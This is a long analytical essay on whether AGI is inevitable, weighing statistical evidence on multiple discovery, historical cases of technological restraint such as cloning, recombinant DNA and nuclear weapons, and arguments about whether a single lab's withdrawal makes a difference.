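The historian Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that multiples are weaker evidence than they seem. He imagined a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded men who each reach up at random. Some apples attract several hands and others none. The chance that one man misses a given apple is 999 in 1,000, so the chance that all of them miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. More generally, if the average idea has μ discoverers and only chance decides who finds what, the share of ideas with exactly k discoverers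 is

P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

Statisticians call this the Poisson distribution. With μ = 1 it gives the following figures, alongside the numbers of discoverers in Merton's collection.

| Number of discoverers | Share of ideas | Expected among 1,000 ideas | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 37% | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 18% | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 6% | 61 | 51 |
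| Four | 1.5% | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 0.4% | 4 | More than a dozen |

In this model, people miss more than a third of the ideas. But a historian sees only the 632 that someone found, and 42% of those (264) have more than one discoverer. The historian could easily conclude that discoveries are inevitable, even though people were picking blindly and missed many of the ideas.

The psychologist Dean Simonton fitted the same distribution to other collections of multiples in the late 1970s and argued that chance could explain the pattern. However, the close match in the table is partly due to Price's choice of a thousand apples. The data test only the proportions between the rows. In the model, ideas found twice outnumber ideas found three times by 3/μ to 1. Merton's counts of 179 and 51 give a μ of about 0.85, which would mean that people missed 43% of ideas. Nobody can check that percentage,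 because missed ideas can't be counted.

The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- All ideas are equally easy to find.
- Each person searches independently, and carries on even after someone else has published.
- The number of attempts is limited.
- Historians are as likely to record a discovery made twice as one made five times.

The first assumption is the most doubtful. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently replaced the same earlier paper in later citations, and treated these as multiples. They found many, but a few discoveries had far more discoverers than the Poisson distribution predicts. Merton's collection had already shown a mild form of this pattern, with a dozen or more cases of five or more discoverers. Papers can replace the same earlier paper without containing the same idea,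 so the method probably counts some discoveries as multiples that aren't. But the pattern makes sense if some ideas are much easier to find than others, or attract many more people.

Suppose that half of all ideas have an average of 1.9 discoverers and the other half have an average of 0.1. People then miss 15% of the first group and 90% of the second, or 53% overall. If every idea had the same average of 1, they would miss 37%, and multiples would be slightly less common. Multiples can therefore be common even when some ideas are very likely to be discovered and others very unlikely.

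The other assumptions could shift the estimate either way. If scientists drop a subject once someone else publishes, as Merton thought, the records contain fewer independent discoverers than there would otherwise have been. If people keep searching, μ rises, and at μ = 3 they miss only 5% of ideas.

### How often people discover the same thing

Lists of multiples don't show how many discoveries had only one discoverer. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that tried to measure how often multiples occur. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, about 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If the average project was half finished, this would eventually happen to roughly 2.5% of projects. Structural biologists record their protein models in a shared database before publication, and a study of this database found that more than one team had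 worked independently on 2.9% of proteins. The rate was far lower among patents. The American patent office used to hold proceedings when two applicants claimed the same invention, and Clancy estimates that these affected about 0.02% of patents.

If there is a constant 2–3% chance each year that someone else will make a given discovery, there is a better than even chance that nobody else will make it within twenty years. At 10% a year, the chance that nobody else does is only 12%. For important ideas, the yearly chance may well be closer to 10%. In the protein database, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for papers on proteins with only one.

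Periods when scientists were cut off from one another give a rough check on these estimates. During the First World War, the titles of papers by scientists on opposing sides grew less similar each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians around Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold developed fields that Americans had largely neglected. In 1990, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague for help with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems.

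Clancy concludes that the broad structure of human knowledge is robust, but its finer details are not. Discoveries are most fragile when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them. Similarly, Lemley finds that the exceptions, inventions with a single inventor, often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

Potter's results for major inventions also suggest that the main course of technological development is robust. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, he checked about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, which avoids the bias of collecting only known cases of multiple invention. He found that multiple invention was "extremely common", as quoted by (Roughly) Daily (2025). This is consistent with the low rate of multiple invention among patents, because most patents are for minor improvements.

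Many well-funded teams already consider AGI an important goal, so if one lab closed, or its founders had never met, others would probably reach the same result. But some of the steps on the way may depend more on chance. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 as a method for translating text. Few people then foresaw what it would lead to, and nobody can say how long the field would have waited for something equally good.

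Multiple discovery also requires many people to work on the same problem. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that researchers had hardly begun to identify. We know who succeeded, but usually not how many others tried and failed. He argued that if funders tried to avoid duplication by paying only one team per problem, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. Multiples are therefore good evidence that one lab can't prevent AGI by withdrawing, but no evidence about what would happen if nearly all labs stopped, because people were free to keep working in every case on the lists.

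### Outsized events and coordination

Other critics of Barnett and colleagues object that a few people and moments have far more influence than the rest, as when a single Soviet officer's judgement may have averted a nuclear war. China had movable type centuries before Europe, but the technology changed society faster in Europe, where printers needed only a few dozen letters rather than thousands of characters. The scientific revolution may have depended on unusual features of European society, such as the Catholic Church's weakening of extended families, which some scholars think encouraged people to form universities and other associations. The critics argue that if many such accidents add up, histories of technology should drift further apart over time.

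But differences can also shrink. The critics think technology behaves like the doubling rule, which magnifies small differences, while Barnett and colleagues think it behaves like the halving rule, which reduces them. The evidence on multiple discovery suggests both are partly right, because differences tend to shrink for important and widely sought inventions but grow for details.

A determinist can accept that some events have enormous effects but question whether those effects include preventing a technology. An event could change who prints the first books, or delay printing by two hundred years, without preventing it. To prevent printing, the event would have to block every other route to it. A nuclear war that destroyed civilisation might do that, but a founder's early death would not. Barnett and colleagues concede, though, that people can cause delays, and for people alive today a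 delay of two hundred years is effectively the same as prevention.

Drago thinks that people can do more than delay a technology. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before either could compete with coal, and the subsidies helped make them cheap. He thinks modern AI was also deliberately accelerated, since OpenAI began as a non-profit with money from donors who expected no return. Barnett and colleagues argue that energy is an easy case because it has many substitutes, and they explain the restrictions on nuclear power the same way. Drago can answer that solar power became a good substitute only because people chose to invest in it. It may likewise depend on investment whether AI that assists workers could compete with AI that replaces them. Drago, like Barnett and colleagues, has a commercial interest here, since his company, Workshop Labs, is building AI meant to serve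 individual people.

Drago's most serious charge is that the theory is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people develop had decisive advantages and that any they don't develop had advantages that were too small or too slow. Barnett and colleagues treat human cloning in roughly this way, arguing that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. Their explanation may be correct, but it isn't a successful prediction, because they already knew that nobody had developed human cloning. They could answer the charge by ranking technologies in advance by the size and speed of their advantages, and then checking whether people ever gave up the highest-ranked ones.

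Another reply is that humanity can get better at coordinating. Today it is divided into competing companies and states, and nobody directs it as a whole. But people have built larger and larger organisations, and new technology might help them negotiate and monitor agreements. A civilisation that could act on a common plan could decide which technologies to develop. This reply challenges the condition on which Dafoe's mechanism depends, that rivals fail to restrain one another.

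A determinist has two answers. First, coordination has to come before the technology it is supposed to control, and nothing guarantees that it will. Second, competition has shaped the growth of organisations so far, since states often grew larger to fight other states. Both answers are reasons to think coordination is less likely, but neither shows that it is impossible. The claim that AGI is inevitable then depends on a forecast about politics, which studies of invention can't settle.

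### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a more careful version of the determinist view in "The Future of Humanity" (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then all "important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" will be obtained.

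Bostrom compares technological development to pouring sand into a box. The way someone pours determines where the sand piles up first, but if they keep pouring, it eventually fills the whole box. The sand stands for research effort, and the box stands for everything that technology could make possible. In his view, even a neglected capability will come within reach, because progress elsewhere provides an indirect route or makes the direct one so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

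This claim is weaker than the view of Barnett and colleagues in two ways. It concerns capabilities, such as the ability to do all intellectual work by machine, and leaves open which designs provide them. It also leaves open the order in which technologies are developed. In 2002 Bostrom had recommended speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, which he called differential technological development. That advice would be useless if the order were fixed.

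The conjecture also has no deadline. It is compatible with AGI being built in 2037 or in the year 5000, so it does not support the prediction that AGI will be built by 2040.

Bostrom notes that the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort to produce. People might also leave some possible technology undeveloped forever while research continues in other fields. For example, they might permanently ban AGI but keep improving their computers. The sand analogy shows why such a ban would be hard to maintain. As chips became cheaper and scientists learned more about the brain, building AGI would take fewer people and less money, so the ban would have to become stricter to remain as effective.

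Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't follow that humanity will build AGI. That conclusion also requires that AGI is possible and that development efforts do not effectively cease. War, collapse, extinction or a decision to stop all technological development could end those efforts.

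## Technologies that were stopped, delayed or redirected

People have often held back from particular technologies, though nobody has ever stopped all technological development. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives examples including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. A longer list by Maas has about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need checking.

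Barnett and colleagues accept that people sometimes hold back a technology, but they think this works only when it has good substitutes or its advantages are slow to arrive. They expect AI that replaces workers to have no substitute and to bring benefits quickly. If they are right, past restraint does not show that AGI can be stopped.

To test their rule, we need cases in which somebody gave up something valuable. The research group AI Impacts looks for these in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts if someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but decided against pursuing it because it would harm others. Projects that people dropped as bad investments don't count.

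### Cloning and heritable gene editing

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries later banned human cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it. The United States never passed a federal ban. There is still no good evidence that anyone has cloned a person. The company Clonaid said in 2002 that it had, but never offered proof.

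Human cloning was not very tempting, because a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other and few people want one. The procedure is also unreliable. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and in 2018 Chinese scientists needed 79 embryos and 21 surrogate mothers to produce two cloned monkeys. A doctor who tried this with people would probably cause many miscarriages, so people had both self-interested and ethical reasons to hold back.

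Editing the genes of embryos is easier, and the children born from those embryos can pass the changes on. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none explicitly permitted it. The restraint had already failed once, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls. A third child with edited genes was born later, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. There was no rush to imitate him, but in 2025 a start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing can be made safe.

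### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Some of these would have put genes from tumour viruses into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut, and the group worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Laboratories seem to have complied, even though the experiments promised important discoveries and the group had no legal power to stop anyone.

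The pause lasted about seven months, until around 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Some experiments required bacteria that had been weakened so they couldn't survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health imposed similar rules on the researchers it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not occur.

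Commercial and scientific rivalry strained the rules. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the institutes had not yet approved. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. By 1982 bacteria were producing human insulin for patients, so the pause did little to delay the technology's benefits. But the organisers of the pause had only wanted time to work out how to proceed safely.

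### Biological and nuclear weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. His advisers thought that nuclear weapons already deterred attacks and that biological weapons would mainly help poorer countries. A treaty that took effect in 1975 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them in Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and Russia admitted its existence in 1992.

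Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but as of 2026 only nine do. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. If that count includes all nine nuclear powers, 22 to 29 countries, or about three quarters, gave up their programmes or plans. However, the count gives a discussion in a ministry the same weight as a working factory. South Africa is the clearest case of a country giving up nuclear weapons, because it built six bombs and then dismantled them.

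Several things held these countries back. Most states joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came with inspections. The United States promised to defend its allies, and threatened to withdraw support from South Korea and Taiwan if they continued their nuclear weapons programmes. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold equipment for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea. This restraint limited which countries had the weapons, but it came too late to prevent their invention.

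### Mirror life

Mirror life is a more recent case, and nobody has created it yet. Many molecules in living things could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life overwhelmingly uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of scientists, 38 according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, warned that such bacteria might escape immune systems, antibiotics and natural predators, and cause unstoppable infections in people, animals and plants.

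Some of the scientists who issued the warning had worked towards mirror life themselves. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that as recently as 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells. The scientists now believe that nobody is trying to create mirror bacteria. Several American funders have said they won't pay for such work. A UNESCO committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, but none was in place in February 2026.

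In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Institutions that take no federal money can still do the work, although they might lose future grants, and a full ban would need new legislation. The policy also covers many experiments on ordinary germs. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's objection that stopping such research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

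Scientists disagree about how much to limit mirror biology. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, so few people want to ban them all. A mirror ribosome, the machinery a cell would use to make mirror proteins, would make these drugs easier to produce but would also be a step toward mirror cells. According to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the adviser Gérard Escher argued for a few narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders.

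There is limited time to settle this. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to thirty years. Laboratories have already built several of the parts, including enzymes, according to a United Nations advisory board quoted by BBC Science Focus. The danger is also uncertain. Ireland reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but there is less evidence that the bacteria could evade our immune systems.

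### Testing the substitutes rule

Most of these cases fit the rule that Barnett and colleagues propose. Cloning gives nobody a quick advantage, and chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror cells. The recombinant DNA pause was only a delay, and they concede that delays are possible. The United States could give up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but built biological ones anyway. The Soviet case shows that having a substitute is not enough to ensure restraint, which is consistent with the rule because the rule is about when restraint can succeed.

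Nuclear weapons fit the rule less easily. Barnett and colleagues call technologies like these the true test, because nothing else is nearly as powerful, and note that many countries built them. But more countries considered building them and did not. American protection may have been a substitute for Japan and West Germany, but Egypt had no such protection. It had fought several wars with Israel, which most experts believed had the bomb, and still ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981. Cost and technical difficulty may have been part of the reason.

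Some countries abandoned their nuclear weapons programmes, which refutes the rule if prevention fails only when every country able to build a technology does so. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that somebody will build the technology, as happened with nuclear weapons in 1945. Barnett and colleagues need only this weaker claim to conclude that someone will build AGI. But they also say that any nation that chooses not to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind. Germany and Japan became rich without nuclear weapons, so forgoing a military advantage doesn't always have that effect. AI could be different, since it might raise economic growth itself.

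They offer two other examples of failed restraint. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. In both cases, a government wanted to keep using an existing technology while controlling its spread. Getting everyone not to create a technology is a different problem, and may be easier or harder.

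A technology can also go unused despite large expected benefits. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that cooling the planet artificially, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, a return of at least 100 to 1. Yet no country has done it, and opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments.

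However, a country that cooled the planet would share the benefits with everyone, including its rivals. AI Impacts says that uncertainty about who could capture the value is the main reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. So how much of a technology's value its builder can keep may matter more than whether the technology has a substitute. By that standard AGI would be very tempting, since a company could sell the AGI's work directly.

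Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues first say technologies appear almost spontaneously once they are possible, then limit this claim to technologies with decisive advantages. Narrowing a claim to make it more accurate is reasonable, but someone still has to judge, before knowing the results, which advantages are decisive.

Kennedy's warning is the closest thing to an advance prediction that can be checked against what happened. He thought the attractions of nuclear weapons might lead 15 or more countries to acquire them within a couple of decades. Far fewer did, which is a reason to distrust predictions based on military advantage alone. But he described this only as a possibility, and governments then worked hard to prevent it.

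Barnett and colleagues' rule would be wrong if nobody built a technology for several decades even though it had no close substitute, several countries or companies could build it, and it would bring its builder great wealth or power within a few years. None of the cases here clearly meets all these conditions, so the rule has survived, but it has not faced many difficult tests.

### Missing cases and unfinished ones

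We also can't work out how often restraint succeeds just by counting known cases, because this makes restraint look rarer than it is. Maas points out that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but pay little attention to technologies that nobody built. For example, few people have heard of Edward Teller's plans for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

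Abandoned technologies can also be mistaken for evidence of human choice, because some would never have worked or would have lost to something better. Maas suggests that electric cars declined in the early twentieth century partly because people saw petrol cars as more masculine. But the batteries of the time were heavy and stored little energy, which may be enough to explain the decline.

These errors can be large. Suppose people have considered 100 dangerous technologies, of which 60 were workable and 40 were not. They built 30 of the workable ones and chose not to build the other 30, so the true rate of restraint is 50%. A historian who knows about all 30 that were built but only ten of the workable ones that weren't would estimate the rate at 10 out of 40, or 25%. Another who knows about all 100, but mistakes the 40 unworkable ones for cases of restraint, would estimate it at 70%. Nobody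 knows the real numbers, so lists like Maas's can show that restraint is possible, but not how likely it is.

Restraint that has held so far may also fail later. If a ban has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it has about a 75% chance of lasting 29 years, the time since Dolly, but only a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. The record on cloning is therefore compatible with a ban that will almost certainly fail eventually. Barnett and colleagues are right that one generation is weak evidence, but for the same reason it can't show that human cloning is only a matter of time.

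A taboo can also end suddenly. For decades, climate scientists avoided research on artificially cooling the planet. According to AI Impacts, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold.

### Timing, order, form and control

A temporary ban can help if people use the time well. The seven-month pause before the Asilomar conference was long enough for biologists to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. The rules also shaped the technology itself by requiring weakened bacteria for riskier experiments. People can also choose who controls a technology. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and the weapons stayed under national control, but their existence didn't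 make that outcome inevitable.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than their dates. This is why Bostrom recommended differential technological development, which puts protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. If a dangerous technology arrived in 2037 and an effective safeguard in 2042, people would be unprotected for five years. Delaying both by ten years would leave the gap just as long, but delaying the dangerous technology by three years and getting the safeguard two years earlier would close it.

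Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) describe several ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. It can make the dangerous technology safer, as weakened bacteria did for genetic engineering. It can protect people from the harm, as a vaccine does. It can also provide the same benefits with less risk, as solar power does compared with coal. Safeguards often come late unless someone makes an effort. The United States only began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, more than fifteen years after Hiroshima.

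One difficulty is that a safeguard may depend on the technology it is meant to control. If researchers need to study an advanced AI system for five years before they can make it safe, delaying its arrival won't shorten that period, although limiting its use during those years might help. A second difficulty is that the same research can improve both safety and capability. Methods that make AI systems follow instructions more reliably also make them better products, which could bring more powerful systems sooner. Drago, who supports the policy, accepts that it requires a great deal of money and a clear idea of which problems to avoid.

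### How a temporary subsidy can redirect research

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous gave a more precise account of how people can steer technology in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In their model, an economy can produce goods with clean or dirty technology, and scientists work on whichever is more profitable to improve. If buyers can easily switch between the two, the more advanced technology has the larger market and offers more to build on, so it attracts the research and gets further ahead.

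Let A_c and A_d be the productivity of clean and dirty technology. If research is equally difficult in both fields, and we leave out a small correction for progress in the current period, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

(A_c / A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Here ε measures how easily buyers can replace one kind of input with the other, and α is the share of machines in production. If ε is greater than 1, the exponent is positive, so research is more profitable in whichever field is ahead.

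The economists ran simulations with α = 1/3 and, in one version, ε = 3, which means that the relative profit from clean research depends on clean technology's relative productivity raised to the power 4/3. Suppose clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology. Clean research then earns 0.5^(4/3), or about 40%, as much as dirty research, so no scientist chooses it. A subsidy that multiplies its profit by slightly more than 2.5 would attract all of them. If their work raises productivity by 2% a year, clean technology catches up after about 35 years. The government can then end the subsidy, because clean research will remain more profitable without it.

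Waiting makes this more expensive. If the government starts 20 years later, dirty technology will have improved by another 49%. Clean research then earns only about 23% as much, and the subsidy has to last 55 years.

Redirecting research isn't always enough to prevent an environmental disaster. If ε is greater than 1 but less than 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 in this example, a temporary subsidy still moves scientists to clean technology permanently. But the economy also uses more of the dirty input as it grows, so the government needs permanent measures to prevent a disaster.

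Some evidence suggests that research responds in this way. Aghion and colleagues (2016) studied car industry patents and found that companies facing higher fuel prices made more clean inventions. Companies with a history of dirty inventions tended to keep making them. Nuclear power may show the same process in reverse. AI Impacts notes that plants became cheaper to build as countries built more of them, until regulation and public opposition slowed construction around 1970. With fewer plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

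Drago hopes that early investment will do the same for AI that assists workers. He thinks the investment has to come soon, because ordinary people will have less money to spend on such tools if they lose their jobs first. His argument resembles the model's conclusion about delay.

But the model assumes that both technologies can keep improving indefinitely. Barnett and colleagues deny this for AI that assists people. In their example, a thousand autonomous robots can clean a thousand rooms at once, but a cleaner with better equipment can still only be in one. If human time limits assistive AI in this way, it will fall behind again when the subsidy ends. More generally, Clancy argues that early leads often arise by chance and then last, but that this may matter little if only a few of the possible technologies are useful, because people may find those anyway.

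The basic model also has only one government. A country that subsidises assistive AI can redirect its own researchers, but not necessarily those of its rivals.

### How AGI compares with the earlier cases

| Case | How AGI is similar | How AGI is different |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning and heritable editing | Many people object on moral grounds | AGI could bring its builder large profits quickly |
| Recombinant DNA | Some of the researchers gave the first warnings | The developers are companies with billions of dollars at stake, not mainly academic laboratories |
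| Biological weapons | Outsiders find it hard to tell dangerous work from legitimate work | Armies doubted that germ weapons were useful, but AGI would be useful for almost everything |
| Nuclear weapons | Production currently needs scarce equipment and large sites | AI earns money at every stage, and a thief can copy a finished model |
| Mirror life | Useful research leads towards it step by step | No major company depends on creating a mirror organism |

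Maas found that countries and companies were more likely to hold back on their own when a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing during development. Public aversion and having a single institution in charge also made restraint more likely. He thought these features were absent or weaker in AI. Public attitudes can change, but AI products already earn money, and several companies in more than one country are working towards AGI.

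The comparison with nuclear technology is the most encouraging, because advanced AI currently needs large data centres and specialised chips. But AI Impacts points out that inspectors can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction, while a data centre training a dangerous AI system may look just like one updating a search engine. An agreement on AGI would need a way to tell these uses apart, or it could fail as the biological weapons treaty did.

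AI Impacts also sees the regulation of medicine and nuclear power as a partial model for AI. Regulators get the blame if they approve something harmful, but little credit if they approve something useful, so they tend to be cautious even when billions of dollars are at stake. A regulator with the power to block AI systems might behave the same way. But such caution also does harm. Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought COVID vaccines into use more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives.

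How well restraint has to work also depends on the danger. With most earlier technologies, the risk grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear power plants were about twice as dangerous as one. Restraint could therefore do a lot of good even if some countries ignored it. If a single AGI could endanger everyone, restraint would have to work better than it has for nuclear weapons, which nine countries have.

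## The argument that someone else will build it

A lab can agree that AGI is dangerous and still build it, on the grounds that a rival would build it otherwise. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the frontier lab that makes the Claude models, extended this reasoning from companies to countries. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote about "powerful AI", which is close to AGI in the demanding sense: a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work alone for days or weeks. In outline, his argument is:

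1. The recipe for powerful AI is simple. It almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power.
2. If one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast.
3. If all companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going.
4. The technology is so valuable, and agreements so hard to enforce, that nobody could persuade those countries to stop.
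5. So the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, is "fundamentally untenable".

The argument needs a separate reason for a single company, the companies of all democratic countries and humanity as a whole, because each has different powers. Competition is a good reason to think that one company can't prevent powerful AI. For humanity as a whole, Amodei relied on a forecast about what governments would agree to. In the same essay, he criticised people who predict the behaviour of AI from general theory, because "clean-sounding stories" often turn out to be wrong. His forecast could be wrong in the same way, though he had some evidence for it. American policymakers had largely rejected even modest measures, such as tighter controls on chip exports.

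He allowed for a "slight moderation". If democracies denied authoritarian countries the chips they need, the democracies would gain a lead of a few years and could use some of that time to build AI more carefully.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if the country didn't do such research, but points out that someone equally capable would otherwise take the job. Glover observed that a hired assassin could offer the same defence.

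Glover also discussed the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each leaves one person hungry. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, none of them makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers still lose their lunch. Glover thought we should count each bandit's share as a fraction of the harm, even if nobody could notice it.

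If a bandit stays at home, a hundred beans go uneaten, but if a scientist turns down the weapons job, the research may go on exactly as it would have. Which case a lab resembles depends on how much its withdrawal would change.

### How much difference one lab makes

Suppose five labs are trying to build AGI by 2040, and each has a 50% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that all five fail is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. If one lab withdraws, this falls to 94%.

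| Labs still trying | Chance that at least one succeeds | Change from the last withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | |
| 4 | 94% | −3 points |
| 3 | 88% | −6 points |
| 2 | 75% | −13 points |
| 1 | 50% | −25 points |
| 0 | 0% | −50 points |

The last lab to leave makes a difference sixteen times as large as the first, but even the first lab's small difference may be worth making. If AGI built this way would be a disaster, reducing its probability by three percentage points would justify any sacrifice less than 3% as bad as the disaster.

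But real labs don't succeed or fail independently. They use similar methods and many of the same chips. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods are good enough for AGI, and that each lab has a 90% chance of succeeding if they are and a 10% chance if they aren't. Each lab's overall chance is still 50%, but the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is now only 70%, and it falls to 67% if one withdraws. In the extreme case, where the labs either all succeed or all fail, the chance is 50% whether five labs are trying or one, so only the last lab's withdrawal changes it.

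Labs also react to one another. If one closed, its staff and investors might move to the other four. If we again treat the labs' chances of success as independent, a rise from 50% to 58% at each remaining lab would cancel the effect of the closure. But the lab that closed might have been pushing its rivals to hurry or giving them ideas. If their chances each fell to 40% without it, the chance that anyone succeeds would drop from 97% to 87%.

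There is some evidence that a leading lab influences its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, grants that being ahead "accelerates the field". He thinks this influence can also be good, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's racing towards superintelligence induces others to race too. Both effects count against the idea that a lab is fully replaceable, since rivals who copy a lab's safety practices or its speed are responding to what it does.

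Even a lab that is certain to be replaced affects when AGI arrives and who builds it. If the leading lab withdraws and nothing else changes, AGI arrives later by however long the second lab is behind. A lab that is more careful than its rivals may therefore argue that it should stay in the race. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. Someone offers George, an unemployed chemist, a job in weapons research, and if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the work with more zeal.

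This argument claims that taking part makes things better, not that it makes no difference, and whether it does depends on how the other labs respond. Suppose the careful lab has a one in five chance of building AGI first, and its AGI would carry a 10% risk of disaster, compared with 20% for any other lab's. The overall risk is then 18%, down from 20% without the careful lab. But if its presence makes every lab hurry, adding three percentage points to the risk at each, the overall risk is 21%, and the world would be safer if the careful lab had stayed out.

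### What labs can do together

A lab that withdraws alone may achieve little, but that doesn't show that the labs together can't avoid building AGI. Nuel Belnap, who also worked on branching time, and Michael Perloff made this distinction precise in the late 1980s with a logic of action built around the phrase "sees to it that".

At any moment, several histories are still possible, and an agent's choice rules some of them out. In a common version of the theory, an agent sees to it that something happens if it happens in every history the agent's choice leaves open and was not already bound to happen. When a group acts, the histories left open are those compatible with every member's choice.

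Suppose each of the five labs either races or stops, and for simplicity suppose that AGI arrives by 2040 if at least one of them races. There are 32 possible combinations of choices. If a given lab stops, 16 combinations remain, and AGI arrives in 15 of them, so that lab has not ensured that there is no AGI. Any one lab can ensure that AGI arrives by racing, even if the other four stop, so only all five together can prevent it.

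If all five labs race, each of them sees to it that AGI arrives, because each lab's choice was enough to guarantee it and its arrival wasn't settled until they chose. A lab that says AGI was coming anyway is taking the other four labs' choices as given. The other four can say the same, and then every lab treats AGI as unavoidable even though the five of them are bringing it about. Belnap's logic doesn't determine how much blame each lab deserves.

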